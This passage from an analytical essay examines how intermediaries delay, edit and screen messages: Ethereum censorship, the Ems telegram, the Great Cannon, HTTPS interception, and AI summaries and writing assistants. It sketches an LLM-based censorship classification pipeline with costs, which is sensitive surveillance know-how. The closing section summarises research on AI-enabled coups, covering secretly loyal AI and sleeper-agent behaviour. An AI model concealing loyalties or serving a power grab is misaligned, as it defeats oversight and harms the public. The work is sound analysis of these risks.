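A short calculation gives the wait that censors should cause. Let *q* be the share of turns that belong to censors, and suppose that each turn is independent of the last. A transaction always waits for at least one turn. With probability *q*, that turn belongs to a censor and the sender is back at the start. The expected number of turns *N* is therefore

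*N* = 1 + *qN*, which gives *N* = 1/(1 − *q*)

and with 12-second turns the expected wait is 12/(1 − *q*) seconds. The chance that censors hold all of the next *n* turns is *q*ⁿ, so a transaction with a deadline of one minute, or five turns, misses it with probability *q*⁵.

| Share of turns held by censors | Expected wait | Chance of missing a one-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 seconds | 0 |
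| 46 per cent | 22 seconds | 2 per cent |
| One half | 24 seconds | 3 per cent |
| Nine tenths | 2 minutes | 59 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 20 minutes | 95 per cent |
| All | No limit | 100 per cent |

Censors who hold 90 per cent of the turns stop most messages that have to arrive within a minute, but a sender who can wait will still get through. Censors need every turn to block a message outright. Losing the last few honest relays adds far more delay than losing the first few. The average wait grows by 12 seconds when censors go from none of the turns to half, but by 18 minutes when they go from 90 to 99 per cent.

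Wahrstätter and colleagues found that censoring companies made at least 46 per cent of blocks over two months. By the formula, this should have added about 10 seconds to the average wait, but they measured a gap of nearly 21 seconds in November, which would require a share of about 63 per cent. The true share may well have been that high for part of the period, since *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that services promising to follow the sanctions at first supplied over 80 per cent of the blocks that came through relay services. The gap may also arise because turns are not independent. Ethereum picks validators at random, but one builder can win many turns in a row.

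The formula also assumes that censors accept other people's blocks. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that validators with more than half of the votes could exclude a transaction completely by refusing to accept any block that contained it. They would have to reject other relays' work rather than only omit messages, and everyone would notice.

Profit alone might not bring such a coalition together. Validators who shut others out would share the rewards among fewer people, but they would also lose money if detection drove down the currency's price. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) shows that under some conditions the largest validators would earn less by joining than by following the rules, and that the small ones would struggle to reach the required voting power without them. A government order would change these incentives.

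### What happened to Tornado Cash afterwards

The sanctions reduced the use of Tornado Cash much more than the delays can explain. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transactions fell by about 72 per cent after the announcement. An extra 20 seconds will stop hardly anyone who wants to hide a payment, and the program has no deadlines to miss. In Roberts's terms, fear of the law probably deterred these users, and friction did little.

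Over the following year, the share of blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions generally rose. But in August 2023 a court ruled in the Treasury's favour, and some large builders began to comply. Two builders then produced over half of the blocks that included these transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found that such blocks earned lower fees, so the builders who made them were apparently acting on principle. Tornado Cash kept working, but its users now depended on a few companies.

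An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, as the law firm Steptoe recounts in *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Activity had not recovered by June 2025, according to *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025).

Ethereum's block builders can still delay transactions now that the sanctions have ended. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) reports that two builders made over 80 per cent of Ethereum's blocks in 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, builders left an average of 8.3 transactions out of each block even though there was room for them and their fees were high enough. The paper calls this censorship, though builders often do it for profit and not because they object to the sender.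 It also estimates that anyone could keep out a typical transaction by paying builders about €0.10 per block.

Ethereum's developers plan to let a committee of 16 validators list transactions that the next block must include. A single member who refuses bribes could get a transaction onto the list. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that at most 1.55 per cent of validators put the network's principles before profit. At that share, a committee has a 22 per cent chance of including such a member (1 − 0.9845¹⁶). Their test excludes any validator who used a relay service even once, though some of those validators might still refuse a bribe to suppress a particular message.

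### Who gains from hearing first

A relay that controls the order of messages can also profit from reading them before anyone else. Suppose a large order to buy a currency is waiting to enter a block and will push the price from 100 to 104. The builder assembling the block can buy first, let the large order raise the price, and sell immediately afterwards. The original buyer pays more, even though nobody stopped or changed the order. Traders call this a sandwich attack, and it requires both seeing messages and controlling their order.

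Someone who controls when messages arrive can shut a rival out of an auction by holding the rival's bid until bidding closes. In Blockworks's *Ethereum transactions frozen for 12 seconds*, Max Resnick, who studied the problem at the research group SMG, said he worried more about 12-second delays than ten-minute ones. Short delays are cheap to arrange, and many useful auctions would close before the delayed bid got through.

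Relays can also openly sell early access. Until July 2013, Thomson Reuters distributed the University of Michigan's survey of American consumer confidence to most of its subscribers at 9:55 in the morning and to the public at 10:00. Some traders paid extra to get it two seconds before the other subscribers. *Early Peek Advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) found that prices fully adjusted within 200 milliseconds of the early release, so the other subscribers could still trade at a fair price two seconds later but could no longer profit from the news. Thomson Reuters suspended the early release after New York's attorney general began investigating it.

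Political rivals also race to act on news, though the gains from acting first are harder to measure. A ruler who learns on Friday evening that a minister plans to resign can choose a successor and prepare an explanation before Saturday's papers come out. In a coup, both sides try to reach the undecided officers first.

AI systems that read messages and recommend or take action could make short delays more valuable. Suppose two rival offices each take between one and three hours to respond to news, with every time in that range equally likely. An office that hears five minutes early responds first only about 54 per cent of the time, because response times usually differ by much more than five minutes. If both offices use AI systems that respond within one to three minutes, the office that hears five minutes early always responds first.

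This is an inference from arithmetic, and no study cited here has tested it in politics. The nearest evidence comes from financial markets. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied brief price differences between two American investments that track the same share index. A typical difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005, but faster computers had cut this to 7 milliseconds by 2011. The profit from each difference stayed about the same, so traders were competing for similar profits with much smaller head starts.

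In politics, unlike trading, many responses involve moving people. If police need 20 minutes to cross a town, a faster decision doesn't shorten the trip. Faster decisions should matter most where the response is itself a message or an order to a machine, such as publishing a denial, freezing an account or blocking a call to demonstrate before it spreads.

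## Editing messages: forged, rewritten and summarised communication

Editing can be harder to notice than delay because an edited message may look normal, so the recipient acts on words the sender never chose. On 13 July 1870, Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the North German Confederation, shortened a telegram about his king and gave it to the press. France declared war six days later.

### What Bismarck did to the Ems telegram

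Spain had offered its vacant throne to Prince Leopold, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia, and France objected so strongly that the prince's father withdrew the candidacy. The French ambassador, Count Benedetti, then met Wilhelm in the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to approve such a candidacy again. He refused. Heinrich Abeken, an official travelling with the king, telegraphed an account to Bismarck in Berlin and passed on the king's permission to tell the press about the demand and its rejection. *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)* contains English translations of both the telegram and Bismarck's press release.

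In Abeken's telegram, the king had told Benedetti that he was waiting for news from the prince's family, and a letter then arrived confirming the withdrawal. Partly because of the new demand, the king decided not to see Benedetti again, and sent an adjutant to tell him that the news was confirmed and that he had nothing further to say. Bismarck cut the letter, the confirmation and the king's reasons for refusing the promise. In his press release, Benedetti made the demand, and the king "thereupon" refused to receive him and had nothing further to say. Those closing words had followed an answer to Benedetti's question in the telegram, but in the press release they looked like a dismissal.

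In the memoir extract *Bismarck Remembers the Evening the Ems Dispatch was Edited (July 13, 1870)*, Bismarck later denied having added or altered anything. He attributed the effect to the shortened form, which made the announcement seem final, rather than to stronger words. He was largely right about the effect, but he did add a claim that Abeken had not written. His version opens by stating that the Spanish government had officially informed France of the withdrawal, which made the further demand look less reasonable. Radax (2011) points out in *Die Kraft des Taktischen* that Bismarck knew the news had come directly from the prince's father.

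Bismarck also adapted the message to its readers. His cuts had removed Abeken's description of Benedetti as pushy, but he put the accusation back in a coded note to the Prussian envoy in Munich, intended for the Bavarian king, who had a strong sense of royal dignity. Envoys in London and St Petersburg received similar instructions.

The telegram was misleading before Bismarck edited it. According to the telegram, Benedetti intercepted the king, but Radax concludes from the king's later statements that the king had walked up to Benedetti. Bismarck also did not know that the king had sent word that afternoon that he fully approved of the withdrawal. Newspapers then printed the edited text as a report from Ems, which hid Berlin's part in it. The French news agency Havas left the word "Adjutant" untranslated. It meant a senior aide in German but a non-commissioned officer in French, so the king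 seemed to have sent a junior soldier to turn away an ambassador.

Historians disagree about how much the edit mattered. Lothar Gall, a biographer of Bismarck, calls it a slap in the face that Napoleon III could answer only with war if he wanted to survive politically. Eberhard Kolb and Josef Becker blame opposite sides for the war, but both give the edit less weight. Kolb, who places more of the blame on France, sees it more as a pretext than a cause. Becker, who believes that Bismarck deliberately sought a "provoked defensive war" (Becker 2008, *The Franco-Prussian Conflict of 1870*), considers the dispatch secondary because he thinks the two governments would have fought anyway by then.

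The edit probably affected how the war began more than whether it happened. It helped Prussia look like the victim of French aggression, which made it easier for the south German states to join in. It worked quickly because both publics were already angry.

### Altering traffic on its way

Bismarck could edit the telegram because it was addressed to him. Someone who wants to change internet traffic between two other parties has to control a point the traffic passes through, read the traffic, hold back the original and send a replacement that the recipient's device accepts as genuine. Many censorship systems can do only part of this. China's main national filter, the Great Firewall, sits beside the traffic's path and can add forged data to a connection, but it cannot stop data already on its way. The genuine reply therefore still arrives, and researchers can detect the interference by finding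 both the forged and genuine replies.

In March 2015, researchers found a second Chinese system that could also remove the original. Citizen Lab's *China's Great Cannon* (2015) describes how this system intercepted requests for scripts that the Chinese company Baidu supplied to many websites for advertising and counting visitors. It let most requests through but answered about 1.75 per cent with a malicious script, which made the visitor's browser send repeated requests to two targets without the visitor's knowledge. The targets were GreatFire.org, a group that helps people get around Chinese censorship, and two pages that GreatFire ran on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a sample of the traffic that hit GreatFire, two thirds of the 13,183 internet addresses were in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

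Citizen Lab attributed the system to the Chinese government. It found the system on the same links as the Great Firewall at two internet providers, and the two systems seemed to share code. Chinese officials avoided questions about the attack and said that China was often a victim of attacks. The replaced scripts were instructions for browsers, so the episode does not show anyone rewriting a political message. But the system's operators could have used the same ability to change the text of an unencrypted page, even for only a few chosen readers.

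The Great Cannon could replace only unencrypted content, because a browser rejects encrypted data that someone has changed along the way. By 2020, between 74 and 95 per cent of daily web traffic was encrypted, according to *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020). To edit encrypted traffic, a relay has to impersonate the website, which requires a certificate that the user's browser trusts.

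From 17 July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told subscribers to install a government certificate on every device, supposedly for security. Once a device trusted the certificate, a system inside the largest provider's network could decrypt its connections, read them and encrypt them again before passing them on. Sundara Raman and colleagues tested the 10,000 most popular websites and found that the system targeted 37 of them, including 20 Google services and seven sites connected with Facebook. It intercepted connections to 7 per cent of the 6,736 Kazakh servers they tested from North America and 24 per cent of those they tested from inside the country. Nobody had to install the certificate, but people who refused could not open most of the affected sites.

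The researchers found no sign that the system changed any content, although they could not rule out selective changes. The choice of sites suggests the government mainly wanted to read messages. But a relay that can decrypt traffic can also rewrite it. The system ran on and off for 21 days. Google, Mozilla and Apple then blocked the certificate in their browsers, so it no longer worked even for people who had installed it. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the government called the programme a successful pilot that it might use again. Kabyshev, Daiyrbekov and colleagues (2024), in *Kazakhstan*, found signs of similar interception in data from 2021 to 2024, affecting at least 14 sites on at least 19 networks.

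The browser makers could stop the scheme because most Kazakhs used foreign browsers, but Russia has its own. After sanctions in 2022 made it hard for Russian sites to get foreign certificates, the state sped up work on a national certificate authority. Open Technology Fund's *HTTPS Interception* (2025) points out that Yandex Browser, a Russian product, accepts some of that authority's certificates, which is a precondition for interception but not proof of it. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* reports that the digital ministry describes installing its certificate by hand as safe and recommends Yandex Browser as the alternative. A government with influence over both the certificate and the browser would not need to persuade each citizen to install the certificate, and Google and Mozilla could do little to stop it.

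### Editing at the ends of the path

AI features increasingly work on the devices where people write and read their messages. They suggest replies and rewrite drafts for senders, and translate and summarise messages for recipients. Encryption does not protect messages from these features, because users give them the text. The features can also alter a message without having to imitate the sender, because users expect a summary or a polished draft to differ from the original.

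In June 2025, for example, WhatsApp introduced optional summaries of unread messages. Its owner, Meta, says it designed the system so that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read the messages or the summaries. If the system works as described, it prevents them from reading the organiser's call to the demonstration, but it could still summarise the call badly.

Apple's notification summaries, which combine several alerts from one app into a line or two on the phone's lock screen, are the best-known example of how such a feature can fail. In November 2024, a summary of *New York Times* alerts stated that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. In December, the BBC complained that a summary of its alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance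 executive, had shot himself. In January 2025, another summary of BBC alerts declared the darts player Luke Littler world champion before he had played the final.

Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly. In mid-January it suspended them for news and entertainment apps, and it later brought them back as an option with a warning about errors. Nothing suggests that anyone intended the mistakes, and a few notorious examples are not enough to tell how often the summaries were wrong. But the examples show how little a sender can do about this kind of editing. The BBC's alerts were correct, and readers could still open them, but the false version appeared on the lock screen under the BBC's name. Because the phone wrote that version, the BBC had no copy to check.

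Turning a warrant into an arrest resembles Bismarck's edit, because both made an event look more final than it was by leaving out a qualification. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models and found that this type of error is common. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals supported, even when told to be accurate. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. Newer models may do better, and a chat between friends contains fewer careful qualifications than a medical paper. But political messages often depend on qualifications, such as "if the square is open" or "unless you hear otherwise".

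Translation errors can be more dangerous because the reader often cannot check the original. In October 2017, a Palestinian building worker in the West Bank posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him, then released him some hours later after realising the mistake. According to press reports, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

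Rewriting a message before it is sent can also help people. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control for online conversations. In some pairs, a language model suggested politer phrasings to one person, who could accept, change or ignore them. The other person then rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect political opponents. Neither person's views on gun control changed. The researchers had told the model to keep each message's content the same, so whoever writes such instructions has a good deal of control over whether a rewriting tool serves its user.

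Even a tool with no political purpose can change how people express themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural topics, some of them with AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles, making the two groups' texts more alike.

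There is no well-documented public case of a government or company using AI rewriting or summaries to change the political meaning of private messages, but doing so would be technically easy. A company that summarises messages could change its AI's instructions for every user at once, or only for users in one city, without tapping a cable or obtaining a certificate. It would still risk discovery, because anyone who has both the summary and the original can compare them.

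### Writing with an opinionated assistant

When the assistant influences a message while the sender is still writing it, there is no uninfluenced version to compare with the final text. The sender approves that text, so a signature would still confirm that the message was genuine.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of influence by asking 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to argue that social media is good for society in one of these groups and bad for society in the other. Afterwards, the participants answered a survey about their own opinions, and 500 other people judged the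 opinions expressed in the posts.

Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an effect of about the same size in the other direction. Participants' survey answers also moved towards the assistant's position, but by less. Most participants considered the suggestions balanced and did not think they had been influenced by them.

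The experiment covered only one topic, on which many people have mixed feelings, and measured opinions immediately after a short writing task. People being paid to write a post may accept suggestions more readily than they would when writing to a friend. Because the comparison group saw no suggestions, the change in opinion might have come simply from reading one-sided arguments.

Later experiments addressed some of these limits. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 2,582 participants in total, on topics including the death penalty and fracking. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The effect was larger when people received the suggestions while writing than when they read similar arguments as a fixed text, so reading alone does not explain it. Warning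 participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

These results make the basic finding more credible, though some of the same researchers ran both sets of experiments. Neither set shows that the change in attitude lasts for months or affects how people vote. The change to the text matters even if the author's opinion soon returns to what it was. If a widely used assistant made every complaint about the government slightly milder, readers would see less anger than their neighbours felt, and might conclude that few people would join a protest.

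Suggested replies can have a similar effect on tone. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships*, had pairs of people discuss a policy problem through a messaging app. In one experiment with 299 pairs, they made the suggested replies positive or negative, and the emotional tone of the conversations shifted in the same direction.

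### What suspicion does to an honest message

The discussion so far has assumed that recipients trust what they read. Once they suspect editing, they also have to decide how much to believe unaltered messages.

Suppose that a resident asks a reliable friend in the capital whether the army has changed sides. Before reading the reply, she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it has. The relay always passes on a true "yes" but turns a true "no" into "yes" with probability *e*. She can therefore receive a "yes" in two ways. The army has changed sides, which has probability 0.3, or it has not and the relay has edited the reply, which has probability 0.7*e*. By Bayes' rule, her belief after reading "yes" is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

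*P*(changed sides | "yes") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*e*)

Suppose she asks two reliable friends whose replies pass through relays that edit independently of each other. Both relays must then falsify a "no" to mislead her, so *e*² replaces *e*.

| Chance that a relay turns "no" into "yes" | Belief after one "yes" | Belief after two, through independent relays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
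| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At *e* = 1, she receives "yes" whatever happened, so she learns nothing from it and her belief stays at 0.3, as if the relay had blocked the message.

Much less editing can stop her from acting. If she has 10 points to gain and 20 to lose by going to the square, as in the electronic mail game, she should go only if she is more than two thirds sure that the army has changed sides. One "yes" makes her sure enough as long as *e* is below about 0.21. If she thinks the relay changes a quarter of all true "no" replies to "yes", she stays at home even when the "yes" she receives is true.

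Her decision depends on how much editing she suspects, which may differ from how much takes place. If she believes that *e* is 0.1 when it is really 1, a false "yes" leaves her 81 per cent confident, so editing deceives people best when they do not expect it. If she believes that *e* is 0.5 when the relay has never changed a word, an honest "yes" leaves her 46 per cent confident. A ruler who wants to keep people at home may therefore only need to spread a rumour that their messages are being edited.

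The second column of beliefs shows that she can protect herself by getting replies from several friends. At *e* = 0.5, two independent replies leave her belief just short of two thirds, but a third reply would raise it to 0.77. This works only if the replies are edited independently. If all three friends' messages pass through the same company's summaries, and the company falsifies all of them or none, the second and third replies add nothing to the first.

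The calculation leaves out the possibility that her friend is mistaken or lying, which would lower her belief further. It also has the relay editing in only one direction, so a "no" remains completely trustworthy. Someone who knows whom the editing would benefit can use this. A resident who suspects the government of editing her messages should doubt reports that the army is loyal, but reports that it has changed sides become more convincing.

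Some evidence suggests that suspicion has this effect on real people. In another experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, with 219 pairs, people who used more suggested replies came across as more cooperative. But those whose partners suspected them of using such replies came across as less cooperative, whether or not they had used them.

Politicians can also exploit the doubt. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real scandals. In some cases, the politician then falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but generally not when there was a video. These experiments predate today's convincing AI-generated video, which may have made real video easier to deny too.

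## AI that reads, sorts and acts on messages at scale

A ruler can edit, delay or block a message only after finding it. Censors long relied on keyword lists and human readers to find such messages. A keyword list would miss the organiser's call, "Town hall, Saturday, noon," because it contains no suspicious word and could be about a wedding. If the censor adds "town hall" to the list, the filter also catches messages from wedding guests and people asking about building permits, and the organiser can write "the usual place" instead.

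A person who sees the rest of a conversation can usually tell whether a message is about a demonstration or a wedding, but people read slowly. At ten seconds a message, one person reads 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading a billion messages a day would take about 347,000 people. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that China's "public opinion monitoring" industry, which tracks online discussion for officials and companies, employs tens of thousands of people and struggled to keep pace. Human readers can also refuse an order, work slowly or tell a journalist.

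### How a language model sorts a message

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can use the context of a message as a human reader does. Suppose police have closed the square and the organiser writes to the group, "The wedding is still on, same place, noon." A censor with access to the text could handle it as follows.

1. Software at the relay copies the message and adds context, such as the group's name, its last ten messages and the number of members.
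2. It places all this after a fixed instruction that describes a set of categories and asks for the one that fits best.
3. The model calculates a probability for each answer, perhaps 0.85 for "call to gather" and 0.12 for "family event". These numbers may be badly off, so the censor has to check them against messages that people have already labelled.
4. Ordinary software compares the result with thresholds. It might remove anything above 0.95, hold anything between 0.7 and 0.95 for a human reviewer, deliver anything between 0.4 and 0.7 an hour late, and deliver the rest at once. The message about the wedding goes to a reviewer.
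5. The reviewer's decision becomes a new example for training the model.

The censor only has to rewrite a sentence of the instruction to change what the model looks for. A model used to find messages about demonstrations in the morning could be finding complaints about the price of bread by the afternoon, without a new word list or retrained staff.

The Chinese search company Baidu sells a system much like this. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how Baidu's platform uses probability thresholds to block, throttle or queue content. Borderline posts spread more slowly, and users who repeatedly break the rules build up a risk score that brings harsher treatment.

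### A billion messages a day

Suppose people in a country send a billion messages a day, of which 10,000 matter to the censor. A model that detects 99 per cent of these finds 9,900 and misses 100. It also flags some harmless messages by mistake, and because nearly all messages are harmless, these can swamp the rest. Let *w* be the share of messages that matter, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

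*P*(matters | flagged) = *dw* / (*dw* + *f*(1 − *w*))

Here *w* is only 0.00001. The table compares two false-alarm rates, with reviewers taking ten seconds to check each flagged message.

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged each day | about 10 million | about 100,000 |
| Flagged messages that matter | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Reviewers needed to check them | about 3,500 | about 38 |
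| Wrong flags for someone who sends 50 messages a day | one every 2 days | one every 200 days |

These rates are assumed, not measured on a real system, but they greatly affect what the censor can do unnoticed. If the software removed every flagged message at the 1 per cent rate, users would lose a harmless message every other day and soon realise that something was wrong. At the 0.01 per cent rate, most would blame a bad connection. A censor with the less accurate model could delay flagged messages instead of removing them, since few people notice when a harmless message arrives ten minutes late.

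Language models can read messages cheaply. Companies charge for them by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. This comparison with human reviewers assumes a price of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, roughly what OpenAI and Google charged for their smallest models in 2025. It also assumes that a message has 30 tokens, the instruction 1,000 and the model's answer five. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese job advertisements most often offered content reviewers 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. The middle of that range is about $29 per working day.

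| Way of reading a billion messages | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Model, 50 messages for each copy of the instruction | about $7,000 |
| Model, one message at a time | about $105,000 |
| Model, one message at a time with the ten before it | about $135,000 |
| Human readers | about $10 million |

Even a model twenty times as expensive, reading one message at a time, would cost about a fifth as much as the human readers. But at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the 3,500 reviewers who check its work would add about $100,000 a day, nearly as much as the reading itself costs with the cheap model.

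A censor could reduce the checking by having a second, better model read only the 10 million messages that the first one flagged. If the second model had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, about 100,000 false alarms would remain, and together the models would still detect 98 per cent of the messages that matter. In practice, both models would probably misclassify many of the same ambiguous messages, so the improvement would be smaller.

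### Systems in use, products for sale and plans

The strongest evidence of a working system is about equipment that mostly inspects traffic and does not interpret what people write. On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files appeared online from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Geedge & MESA Leak*, Wu calls this the largest leak of internal documents in the Great Firewall's history. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, whom many call the father of the Great Firewall.

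For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) ran a copy of Geedge's firewall on their own machines and worked out the format of its blocking rules. They also found quirks in the code, such as an unusual way of generating random numbers, and used them to recognise the same or similar equipment in the Great Firewall. According to Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China’s Great Firewall*, their research identifies Geedge's device as one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering capabilities.

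The firewall is also used abroad. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) names Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as clients. Internet providers have to install the equipment, and in Myanmar it helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. The firewall can capture unencrypted content. In encrypted traffic, it uses machine learning to recognise VPNs and similar tools (*Exporting the Great Firewall*).

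Geedge has also tested software in Xinjiang that looks for organisers without reading their messages. According to Global Voices, it draws a graph of a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and the websites they visit. It can alert officials when a chosen person enters a certain area, changes SIM card, calls abroad or uses a tool to get around the filters. It also maps where members of a monitored group are, to detect unusual gatherings. These features were being tested, and Global Voices does not report how often the alerts were right.

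The best evidence of AI that interprets content comes from Chinese platforms. Ryan and colleagues report that the technology company Tencent moderates WeChat and QQ, two of China's main messaging services, with its Tianyu system, which it also sells to other companies. Another Tencent product can check workplace group chats, nicknames and announcements. Much of what is known about these products comes from the companies' descriptions of them, so the claim that they block political content in real time is partly advertising.

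Job postings are a useful check on that advertising. Ryan and colleagues studied a sample of 100 postings from 2025 and found that companies were still hiring people to review content and wanted them to have "political acumen" and a sense for what might become news. Reviewers also had to report the software's mistakes to engineers. This suggests that AI does the first sorting while people deal with satire, coded language and shifting political priorities. Ryan and colleagues expect further advances in AI to reduce the need for reviewers.

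A dataset reported in March 2025 shows the instructions in more detail. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. It contained 133,000 items, and each article came with an instruction for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model had to assign the article to one of 38 categories, from sport and culture to politics, and return the answer in a format other software can read. Military information, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority.

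Researchers at the China Media Project gave the instruction and a news article to Baidu's chatbot, which returned a category as instructed. But the project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) notes that nobody has confirmed whether Baidu made the dataset or whether a regulator ordered it. The part the researchers examined contained published articles, not private messages. The categories sorted these articles by subject, so a cheerful bulletin about Chinese and Indian soldiers was as relevant as a story about detentions in Shanghai. The dataset is good evidence that someone was preparing to automate the monitoring of public opinion, but it does not show that the model's answers led to any post being removed.

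A guide from China's internet regulator, translated in CSET's *China Government AI Model Use Guidelines*, encourages government offices to use AI to make surveillance more effective and urges lower-level offices to adopt the same systems as their superiors. European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that the Communist Party's Politburo embraced AI as a tool for controlling the internet at a study session on 28 November 2025. CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with Fergus Ryan, describes AI censorship as already operating at scale, but it draws on research by Ryan's own team at ASPI, so it adds little independent confirmation.

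### Reading a message before the phone encrypts it

End-to-end encryption stops a model on the platform's server from reading a message, but it does not stop software on the phone from reading it. A scanner in the app, the keyboard or the operating system can check the text before the app encrypts it, then let it pass, block it or send a report. That report can reveal the message's contents to someone else without breaking the encryption.

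The Chinese app YY's keyword filter works this way. Zhang and Sastry also cite research that found similar filters in popular Chinese mobile games, whose publishers were largely responsible for maintaining the keyword lists. A scanner could also sit deeper in the phone. Researchers found that Samsung, Xiaomi, Huawei and Realme phones came with system apps that collected data about users and could send it to remote servers. The apps were in a protected part of the phone's storage. They show that a manufacturer can put software with broad access where the owner cannot easily remove it, although these apps were not reading messages for a censor.

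If a small language model replaced the keyword list, the scanner could flag messages by their meaning. The model would run on the owner's phone and use its battery, so scanning a billion messages would cost the censor almost nothing. Only the reports would have to leave the phone, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, an ordinary user's phone would send a false report about every 200 days. But because the model would have to be on the phone, researchers could take it apart and test which messages it flags.

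Governments and companies may want scanners for non-political reasons. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. Security researchers objected that governments could demand that Apple add other images to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. The objection is even stronger for a language model, because whoever controls its instructions can redirect it without supplying examples of the new target.

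### Replacing the people who could refuse

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this dependence and let a very small group, or a single person, seize power.

One way is singular loyalty, in which a leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader. The authors worry most about military robots, but they also expect loyal AI in government to help with surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective if AI could do the work people refused to do. After a coup, the leader could even replace the allies who helped carry it out.

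A secretly loyal system appears to serve the law or the public while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of models without any other person knowing. Those models would then pass it on to their successors, until some of them controlled weapons. Davidson and colleagues support this with experiments on "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until something triggers it. The experiments show that a model can conceal a trained behaviour, but not that it would pass a loyalty on to its successors.

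The third danger is exclusive access, where a few company executives or officials have far more capable AI than anyone else and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough computing power to perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an expert. Even a million copies, each reading one message every ten seconds around the clock, could read over eight billion messages a day.

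All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Davidson and colleagues stress that such AI would have to be much more advanced than anything available when they wrote, in April 2025. Singular and secret loyalty also require governments or armies to put such AI in important positions. Davidson and colleagues identify what would make a coup easier, but they make no claim about how many leaders would try to use AI this way, and their argument has not been tested on any real attempt.

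A ruler also needs the cooperation of network operators and censors. The following example extends the argument to operators by inference. Suppose that cutting off a rebellious region takes 50 engineers and officials, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If software that obeys one office replaces all but five of them, the chance that the remaining five all comply is about 90 per cent.

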